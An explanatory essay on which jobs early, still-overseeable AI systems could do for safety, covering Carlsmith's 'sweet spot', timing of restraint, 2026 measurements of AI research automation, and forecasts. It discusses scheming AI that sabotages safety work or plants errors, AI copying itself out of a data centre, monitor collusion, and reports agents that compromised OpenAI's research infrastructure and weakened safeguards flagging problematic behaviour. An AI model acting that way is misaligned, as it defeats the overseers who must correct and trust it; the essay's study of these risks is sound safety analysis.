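# Choosing What Early AI Should Do Before More Dangerous Systems Arrive

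## The period when AI is useful and can still be overseen

AI systems already help researchers build and test other AI systems. As they improve, they may become able to do transformative work in science, engineering or security while people can still oversee them well enough to prevent a catastrophe. This period may be short, because the same systems can speed up the development of successors that nobody knows how to oversee. People who study AI safety have therefore begun to ask which jobs they should finish before the period ends and which they can leave to later, better systems.

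Suppose a company has an AI system whose copies together do the work of 20,000 good researchers. Its staff expect this work to produce successors they could not control within a year. A rival is four months behind. The company can have the copies develop the next model, which would keep the company ahead. It can also assign them to alignment (making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend), repairing insecure software in power grids and hospitals, designing tests for dangerous behaviour, or developing the inspection technology that a treaty between rival countries would need. All of these jobs need the same chips and the same few hundred employees who can judge the results. Some would take more than a year no matter how many copies worked on them.

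Companies have said in general terms that they would redirect AI labour, meaning the research, engineering and other work that AI systems do, towards alignment and security. But none had committed to redirecting a particular share, according to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in its notes to an October 2025 interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

### What the AI could work on

Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from a series of essays by Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes the series in a personal capacity. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, with its safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The danger begins when the frontier passes the top of the range. Carlsmith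 likens this to exploring a dark cave where some areas contain slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak torch for finding the slime and a heat lamp for melting it, and they need the self-control to stand still until the slime has melted.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) proposes three targets for AI labour and discusses what AI systems could do for each. The first is safety progress, which widens the range of AI capabilities that can be developed safely. The second is risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous the next step in development would be. The third is restraint, which means deliberately slowing or stopping the growth of AI capability.

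Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important application for safety progress. He also includes work that would make the outside world harder for a rogue AI to attack, such as software mathematically proven to be secure, monitoring for AI systems that operate without permission, and cheap diagnostics for engineered diseases. For risk evaluation, AI systems could design and run tests, make forecasts, or help write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Forecasts can eventually be scored against events, and developers can use the scores to train and judge the AI. For restraint, AI systems could look for deals that rivals would accept, or help develop monitoring devices on chips and inspections that protect trade secrets. AI could also play a part in military enforcement, which Carlsmith calls one of the scariest applications on his list.

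All of this work competes with a process that commercial pressure already drives, in which more capable AI speeds up AI research and so produces still more capable AI. Carlsmith calls this the capability feedback loop. At full strength it becomes an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Against it he sets a safety feedback loop, in which people use AI systems they can use safely to improve the three targets, those improvements let them safely use more capable systems, and the more capable systems then do better safety work.

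The safety loop can keep up by extending the safety range faster than the frontier advances, or by strengthening restraint enough to hold the frontier back. Carlsmith points out that if developers hold the frontier still, the AI systems that do the safety work also stop improving, and the safety loop stalls to that extent. He worries more that if safety research has to wait for human researchers while capability research does not, the frontier will soon move beyond the safety range unless there is a great deal of restraint.

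### What opens the window and what closes it

Carlsmith calls one range of AI capability the "sweet spot". Systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint, if people can get them to do that work. They also have no workable way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken.

The second condition is strict because an option counts as workable if it has more than a trivial chance of success. Whether an AI meets the condition depends as much on its surroundings as on the AI itself. The same model might meet it inside a closely monitored data centre but fail it with unrestricted internet access. A system can also meet the condition because it lacks the kind of agency needed to make a bid for power.

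As a rough model, the length of the window is the width of the capability zone divided by the speed at which the frontier crosses it. If better countermeasures make the zone 50% wider but automated research triples the speed of progress, the window ends up half as long as before. People who disagree about whether the window will be useful disagree about the zone's width, the speed of progress, and the ability to slow it down.

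This period begins when AI systems become useful enough, provided that security and monitoring are already good enough to contain them. A developer that neglects countermeasures may never have such a period, however useful its systems are. The period ends when a system gains a workable way to disempower people despite the countermeasures. This could happen through a new model or a decision to give an existing model wider access, since Carlsmith counts what people allow an AI to do as part of its power. The system could also belong to a competitor that has left its safety range while a more careful developer remains within its own.

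In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith separates control over an AI's options from control over its motives. Human societies use both. They make crime difficult and likely to fail, and they also teach children that it is wrong. Inside the sweet spot, control over options is enough to prevent the worst outcome, even if the AI's motives are bad. Beyond it is a zone that Carlsmith calls "spicy", in which AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. On a smaller scale, a company might know that its AI could break through its security and copy itself elsewhere, and trust that the AI does not want to.

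The danger in this later zone is greater when an AI's bid for power is very likely to succeed, when many routes to power are open, and when a single AI could take power alone. The danger is somewhat lower if an AI's misconduct would need a monitoring AI's approval, though this helps less if the two can collude. People can still get useful safety work from AI in this zone and check it, so entering the zone is different from handoff, the point at which people let AI systems manage further development without checking each step.

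Carlsmith doubts that restricting AI systems' options will be enough on its own all the way up to superintelligence, partly because blocking superhuman strategies would take superhuman monitoring. Anyone who means to build superintelligence must therefore eventually leave the sweet spot, and must by then know enough about shaping AI motives to do so safely. The LessWrong commenter kave pointed out that all but one or two of the ways Carlsmith says AI already helps with alignment, such as monitoring a model's reasoning and filtering harmful requests, restrict what AI systems can do, and very few teach anyone how to shape their motives. This is a fair reason not to treat present uses as early progress on the harder problem, though it leaves open what more capable systems could contribute.

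The window when AI is useful and can still be overseen may differ from job to job. Carlsmith suggests that AI might become good enough to help with coordination before it is good enough for alignment research. The order could also be reversed, since AI may be far better at some tasks than at others. If the company's AI wrote excellent code from January but gave sound advice on treaties only from October, and the window closed at the end of December, software repair would have a year and treaty work three months. The window can also close at different times because jobs require different kinds of access. An AI needs access to a power grid to repair the grid's software, but it can forecast elections with much less access.

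### What runs short

Calendar time is the most obvious shortage. Extra copies of an AI can design a factory in an afternoon, but they cannot make the concrete set faster. A job's fixed delay is the part of its duration that more AI labour cannot shorten. If that delay is longer than the remaining window, the job cannot finish in time, whatever its priority.

Computing power for safety work is scarce because the same chips could train the next model. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that automating this research could still fail after the technical problem is solved, because a company may have AI systems that can do alignment research at the level of top human experts and still give the work too little computing power, staff, money or attention from its leaders. He says he has no clever answer to this, and that somebody has to make the investment.

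The human time available for checking AI research is harder to increase. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by a number that either improves or does not. Ordinary science and mathematics rely on experiments and proofs, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy, mostly require reviewers to think the argument through, and their record there is much weaker. A few employees could supervise thousands of AI researchers on work judged by a number, but they would fall behind almost at once on conceptual work. One arrangement Carlsmith considers is to let automated research continue while people review it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This avoids waiting for review, but it depends on reviewers catching the problems.

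*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. On this view, too little checking can lead a company to deploy a misaligned system that it sincerely believes is safe.

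Justified trust, meaning confidence based on evidence about how an AI behaves when nobody can check it, is also scarce. The main threat to it is scheming, in which an AI hides its own aims and behaves well in tests so that it can pursue them later. Carlsmith compares this to managing an employee. Ordinary review is enough if the manager worries only about mistakes, but a manager who suspects the employee of trying to ruin the company needs much stricter standards. A scheming AI might plant errors that surface only long after the review, or withhold good ideas. Scientific review has rarely had to withstand such opponents. Trust also affects the other shortages, since a company with good reason to trust its AI can spend fewer hours checking each result, while a company without it may have to leave most of its AI labour unused.

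### How the window could fail to help

Carlsmith does not assume that the window will be of any use, and gives three main ways in which it might not be.

This period may not exist. By the time AI systems can radically improve safety, they may also be able to disempower humanity despite countermeasures, and the dangerous ability could even arrive first. Some people go further and think that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment by themselves. Carlsmith attributes a version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, who would halt AI development for long enough to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the enhanced humans. He replies that a long global halt would itself be very hard to achieve, and that nobody should give up the most powerful available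 tool before making a serious attempt to use it. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but it is not evidence that the period exists. Nor can a developer safely find out by building more capable systems, since doing so would itself be disastrous if the pessimists are right.

The window may also pass too quickly. A company would need time to notice that it had opened, move computing power and staff to new projects, and learn to check a new kind of output. If those steps take four months and the window lasts five, only one month is left for the work itself. Carlsmith also mentions the opposite mistake of starting too early and spending scarce time on work that a slightly more capable system would have done far more efficiently.

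Or people may be unable to get the useful work out of the AI. This failure could affect safety work more than capability research. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work for an AI to learn from, and much of its output is hard to score, whereas capability research has many clear measures. A scheming AI might also sabotage safety work in particular and do its other work well. The company's systems would then make excellent progress on building their successors but very little on how to control them.

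### When to spend restraint

If a pause would be useful but nobody can sustain one for long, its timing matters. Carlsmith argues that people with a limited capacity for restraint should consider using it inside the sweet spot. An earlier pause provides mostly human work, while a later one means working alongside AI systems that could already disempower people. At the company above, with 300 human safety researchers, a three-month pause before the AI becomes useful provides 75 researcher-years of work. The same pause with 20,000 AI researchers provides 5,000, though only the work that the company can check and trust counts.

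The budget is probably limited. A developer that slows down alone uses up its lead over its nearest competitor, so its pause can last only as long as that lead. An agreement among many developers could last longer, but it would also weaken over time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an illicit project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

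Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) offers a relevant model, in which safety research progresses moderately before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and much faster once researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5 per cent a year before AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for just under four months afterwards, then by 25 per cent over the following year. The first 1.3 years of work with the real system therefore remove about 48 per cent of the remaining risk, whereas 1.3 years of earlier work would remove about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause in this scenario begins when AGI arrives and lasts 1.3 years. In several scenarios, Bostrom finds it best to hurry through the earlier phase.

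This support is weaker than it looks, because the leap in safety progress is an assumption of the model and the conclusion about timing follows almost directly from it. Bostrom also considers only the interests of people now alive, for whom delay is harmful because some will die while they wait. His pause begins with a complete AGI, which might already lie beyond Carlsmith's second condition, where simply studying the system is dangerous.

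Carlsmith himself cautions that using restraint early may not leave less of it for later. An early slowdown could make a later one easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built some of the institutions, and policies that once seemed impossible would look ordinary. A developer that races to the edge of danger while promising to slow down at the last moment also gives others reason to suspect that it won't slow down, or that it will have too much momentum when it tries. He concludes that saving restraint for the sweet spot is a possibility worth bearing in mind, but that the case for it is not conclusive.

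The reservation has gained some support since. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, for example because AI hardware has spread too widely or because somebody has released a catastrophically dangerous model. The point of no return may be impossible to recognise in advance, so Barnett recommends that governments act soon to keep the option open, through measures that cost relatively little today. If that is right, restraint can lose its value while people put it off.

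Much of the conflict disappears once we separate building the means to slow down from actually slowing down. Carlsmith calls the former "building the brakes", and Barnett argues for doing it early. The budget argument is about when to use the brakes, so it only makes sense if they exist. By 2026 Carlsmith had also moved away from the idea of a single pause. He now prefers restraint that applies afresh at each new level of capability, with standards that developers must meet before going on, and he expects the first few years of any delay to be the most valuable.

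### An objection to the whole scheme

In a comment on *AI for AI safety*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Carlsmith's essay describes the debate about AI rather than the problems that future systems will actually present. Wentworth granted that the essay offers "a good ontology of the discourse" and that people's objections fall roughly into Carlsmith's groups. But he argued that what people say about AI reflects social dynamics and is only loosely connected to those problems. Carlsmith accepted that the essay was "at risk of being too anchored on the existing discourse", and asked which considerations it had missed and what it had got wrong.

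Wentworth criticized the underlying diagram in more detail. He accepted a single scale of capability as a simplification, but found the safety range unclear. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable one a real company would deploy safely given its ordinary coordination failures. The gap between the two might be very large. He also asked which developer's frontier and safety range the diagram shows, since survival depends on those of every developer. Carlsmith answered that the earlier essay had named most of these complications, including the number of developers and the many dimensions of capability. He said he had tried more elaborate versions of the diagram and preferred the simple one.

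That is an adequate defence of a teaching diagram, and in the exchange Wentworth did not name a way of failing that Carlsmith's list leaves out. But the criticism matters more for prioritising jobs than for understanding why the period is important. A single scale shows the window opening and closing once, whereas a company deciding what to assign has to estimate an opening and a closing date for each job, based on the staff and security it has. At least one of those dates may depend on a competitor whose systems the company cannot inspect.

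## How long the period may last: OpenAI's 2026 research record and the forecasts

A company that wants to plan around the window needs to know how much of its research AI can already do, and how quickly that share is growing. OpenAI published several measurements of this in autumn 2026, which help establish whether the window has opened. How long it will stay open is harder to measure, and forecasters mostly rely on models of what will happen once AI systems do all the research.

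### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, complete the work the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

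The sample consists of tasks that researchers delegated during their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI has since updated the method, and the November figures count only tasks that agents finished without a person stepping in. This condition is strict, since people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September analysis.

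OpenAI warns that the increase does not measure capability alone, because researchers may also have changed what they delegate. If researchers stopped asking agents for the kinds of code they wrote badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. The figures could also understate improvement, because researchers delegated more high-level work as the year went on. A doubling in seven months probably reflects some real improvement, but these figures cannot show how much.

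Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A research project involves many such tasks. If a project had five steps and agents succeeded at each 46% of the time, independently, they would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. At 79% a step, they would finish it 31% of the time. A company whose agents complete half their tasks may therefore still need people in almost every project.

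OpenAI's researchers still use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment about what to investigate. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from earlier in the year, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

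Measurements at Anthropic point the same way. By the company's own index, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used in the index. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

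### The fall in pretraining loss

Four days after the figures on agents were published, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the piece of text that comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better prediction. If a model always gave the correct continuation a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 using natural logarithms.

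GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Analysing these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

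Any forecast depends heavily on which line is used. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, while at the older rate it would need almost three years. The newer rate is based on less than a year of data from a single company, which scored its models on a small set of code from its own codebase.

The acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power would then have reached its models almost at once, around March 2026. gw does not insist that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up and should flatten when the backlog runs out.

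OpenAI's earlier results fit that account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Some of the sevenfold increase therefore comes from comparing 2026 with an unusually slow period. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces.

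AI became much more capable during those slow years, which limits what we can infer from loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that progress on three of its four capability measures sped up around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The fourth measure, based on coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

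Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same reservation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. He calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the period could end even if loss stopped falling tomorrow.

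### Whether the window has opened

The period has probably begun for some jobs. Mathematics is the clearest case, since a checked proof is useful whatever the motives of the system that found it. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The AI's work was very valuable and people could correct it, but they needed time.

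The evidence is much weaker for jobs that depend on judgment. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote for its researchers, and the interviews in November suggest that people still had reason to do the planning themselves. A 46% success rate on research tasks therefore doesn't show how well the same agents would design a treaty or decide which safety problem matters most.

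These measurements don't show when the window will close, because that depends on countermeasures as well as capability. Capability is also becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this difficulty for the skills relevant to AI research.

Events inside OpenAI are more relevant than its success rates to when the period will end. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and tightened its monitoring. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. In both cases people found the problem and responded, which counts as oversight, but the agents had got further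 than their developers intended.

A developer's response can also have less effect on overall progress than it seems. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. In OpenAI's analysis, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models made up about 85% of the drop, so total computing power hardly changed. Predicting when the window will end would require predicting many such decisions at several companies.

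### How automation could change the speed

How long the period lasts depends partly on how fast AI moves through Carlsmith's sweet spot. Most quantitative work concerns that speed, estimating how much faster AI would improve if AI systems did all the research and how long the faster pace would last.

Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, has modelled this in Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The paper considers an intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms and data alone, while the number of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the physical limits of software efficiency, and the rate at which research yields diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden put the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times the earlier pace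 of software progress. The rate of diminishing returns is the hardest of the three to estimate.

They express the returns as r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But good ideas become harder to find, so the next doubling takes more research than the last.

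Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes two months. If r is 1.2, near the middle of Forethought's range, each doubling needs about 1.8 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes about 0.9 times as long, and five doublings take about eight months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long as the last, so five doublings take more than five years. Progress keeps accelerating until it nears the limits of software if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes.

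Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgments based on uncertain inputs, and they can't yet be checked against observation because nobody has seen fully automated AI research.

Limited computing power could lower these figures, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments, AI that makes the thinking and coding ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. OpenAI expects computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers already seem to value computing power highly. When they were asked in a survey what they would give up to keep their coding agents,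 the median answer was 40% of their team's staff but only 30% of its computing power.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks progress could be very fast despite this. In Patel's summer interview *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), his median forecast is four or five years' worth of AI progress in the first year after AI systems match the top human experts in AI research. He accepts that this would mean overcoming "a huge amount of diminishing returns". The supply of chips could not grow in one year as much as it usually does in five, so better methods would have to make up the difference. He estimates very roughly that five years' worth of overall progress would require eight years' worth of improvement in methods.

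Greenblatt tests the idea on GPT-3, from 2020. Anthropic's Mythos used about a thousand times as much computing power. With today's methods, he thinks, a developer could use GPT-3's computing power to train a model somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years earlier. So more than six years of improvements in methods produced about three years of overall progress. At that ratio, five years of progress would take closer to ten years of improvements in methods than the eight in his estimate. Greenblatt says that GPT-3 may be too old to be a good example.

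His case also depends on AI research being easy to practise. Developers can have an AI train thousands of small models and reward it when they improve. They can see progress along the way, and separate improvements usually add up. He expects AI to have most trouble with decisions about very large experiments, which a company can run only a few times. Developers can reduce that problem by doing more of their work with smaller models, though this makes the final result somewhat worse.

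Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, was doubtful at the time. He thought AI progress had relied heavily on data from human experts, and that AI had not yet produced new theories on the scale of group theory. He also wasn't sure that an AI trained on research problems would become good at running a chip factory or getting a bill through Congress. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on data, and that a capable AI could learn a new field on the job. He said, for example, that an AI can learn unfamiliar software in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel said that how well such skills transfer was a crux, and that only experience would settle it.

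### The forecasts compared

Patel has since come to mostly agree with Greenblatt. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. This reasoning assumes that AI research resembles mathematics in the relevant ways, as Greenblatt had also argued. The comparison is reasonable for work with a clear score, such as lowering a model's loss, but less convincing for choosing large experiments, where an AI gets few attempts and each one uses a lot of computing power.

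Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast two weeks later, expects a longer wait. In his earlier essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that researchers and computing power complement each other, so adding AI researchers without adding chips soon stops helping. He also thinks AI still lacks many of the abilities that ordinary jobs require. If he is right, AI could automate most of the coding at a company like OpenAI without setting off an intelligence explosion.

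Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will transform society quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argues that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

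| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Company goal: March 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Summer 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median around 2030 or 2031 |
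| Greenblatt | Summer 2026 | AI beats all humans at any job | Median around 2033 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI transforms the economy and society | Decades |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. People would still supervise the system OpenAI aims to build by 2028, so the company could meet its goal on time and Greenblatt's date for full automation could also be right. If Greenblatt saw AI fully automate AI research, he would expect it to beat people at every job probably within a year. His median dates for those two milestones are two or three years apart, which overstates the delay he expects.

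The remaining differences are mostly about bottlenecks. Greenblatt and Patel expect skill at measurable research problems to carry over to the rest of the work, and expect AI researchers to get much more out of the chips they have. Erdil expects the chips to limit their progress. But even he puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about one in five, so a company using his forecast would still need a plan for a short window.

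The argument about slow adoption has less bearing on the length of the window. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a few companies that adopt new AI almost immediately. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled in value between mid-August and October. Slow adoption elsewhere might make it harder for an AI to gain power over society, as Narayanan and Kapoor would stress. But it would also delay useful work, since a hospital that takes three years to replace its software gets little protection from an AI that can repair the code in a day.

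On these dates, the time available depends on the job. If AI is already good enough to repair software and Greenblatt's median is right, there are four or five years to do that job before AI research is fully automated. A job that needs expert judgment might become possible only shortly before that point, and would then have to be done during a year or so of extremely rapid progress. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of the loss data, uses a planning range of six to eighteen months.

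## Ajeya Cotra's proposal to redirect AI labour

Cotra gave that range in her October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, released in 2026. She was then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where she had led grantmaking for technical AI safety research. She said that once it becomes clear that AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, the progress people had expected over ten to thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months. She therefore proposed that society, at that point, redirect as much AI labour as it can from improving AI to protecting people from later generations of it.

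Cotra's default estimate was about twelve months between automated research and uncontrollable superintelligence, which the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, summarised as "perhaps a year or less". She did not want anyone to wait until research was automated before using AI for protective work. She singled out that point because such a short deadline rules out slow projects, and because AI that is very good at AI research might also help people fill the gaps in what AI can do.

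Cotra argued that people have often used a technology to deal with the problems it created. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but they also let the police chase the gunmen. Similarly, AI could help manage the risks from its successors, as in Carlsmith's safety feedback loop. The comparison makes the plan seem less strange, but police forces had decades to buy cars, and she acknowledged that there would be especially little time to use AI this way.

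### The jobs on her list

Cotra calls alignment the foundation of everything else, for the first systems and for every generation they help build. Much alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, which AI already does comparatively well. Researchers have since begun to test how much alignment research AI can do alone.

In cyber defence, AI could find and repair flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use similar AI to find them. Defenders began to try this on a large scale in 2026. In biodefence, AI could help people detect unfamiliar pathogens, develop medical countermeasures and manufacture protective equipment.

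The rest of the list concerns reasoning, negotiation and collective decisions. AI could search a huge number of policies for one that most people would accept, or help the United States and China find an agreement that benefits both. The host mentioned other problems, such as how countries should divide the resources of space, and Cotra placed many of them in this group. Better tools for finding the truth and reaching compromises would help with all of them, though Forethought argues that people can postpone some questions like these.

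The host suggested that alignment might be the worst job to give an AI that nobody trusts, because the AI would be aligning itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to threaten people with a bioweapon later would have a reason to do biodefence badly. It would also have a reason not to improve people's thinking, since they might then realise it was misaligned.

She is right about the motive, but some jobs offer fewer opportunities for sabotage. Engineers can test whether a mask stops particles without trusting the AI that designed it. Nobody has an equally direct way to test whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable successor, so alignment work depends more on human checking, which is already scarce.

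### Between racing and pausing

Cotra describes racing and pausing as two ends of a scale, which measures how much of the world's AI labour goes into making AI more capable and producing more of it. Racing is 100% and pausing is 0%. She thinks the default is close to 100%, and that companies and governments could choose any point in between. The purpose of a pause would be to move AI labour from improving AI to the protective jobs.

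Cotra would like the transition to take ten or twenty years rather than one. She prefers slow, steady progress to a ten-year pause, because she thinks a sudden jump when the pause ended would be more dangerous. She would also accept some progress in capability if it made AI much better at, for example, biodefence without making it uncontrollable.

How much time a given cut would gain depends on how strongly the speed of research responds to computing power. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes as a baseline that the speed changes with the square root of the computing power a company uses for capability research:

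speed ÷ normal speed = √(computing power ÷ normal computing power)

Applied to Cotra's default of twelve months, and ignoring the growth of computing power, the formula gives these results:

| Computing power left for capability research | Speed of progress | Length of a twelve-month period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal | 100% | 12 months |
| 50% | 71% | 17 months |
| 25% | 50% | 24 months |
| 10% | 32% | 38 months |
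| 1% | 10% | 120 months |

On Gan's assumption, a company that cut its capability research in half would gain only about five months, so a moderate redirection helps mainly by getting more protective work done. The tenfold slowdown that Cotra would like requires a 99% cut, and a deeper one if the company keeps adding chips. If speed rose in direct proportion to computing power, a 90% cut would be enough.

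Companies could also take the computing power from customers. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If customers gave up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the company did more of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. Acting early helps because safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. This reason is more informative than the size of the reduction, since the starting probabilities are assumptions.

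Gan finds that also cutting capability research would improve these results by less than one percentage point. But this depends on how companies use their chips. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, Gan finds that customers would lose less if the computing power came from capability research.

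### Noticing in time, with the right abilities

Cotra's plan depends on a window that lasts at least six months even if nobody slows development, and on people noticing that window as it approaches.

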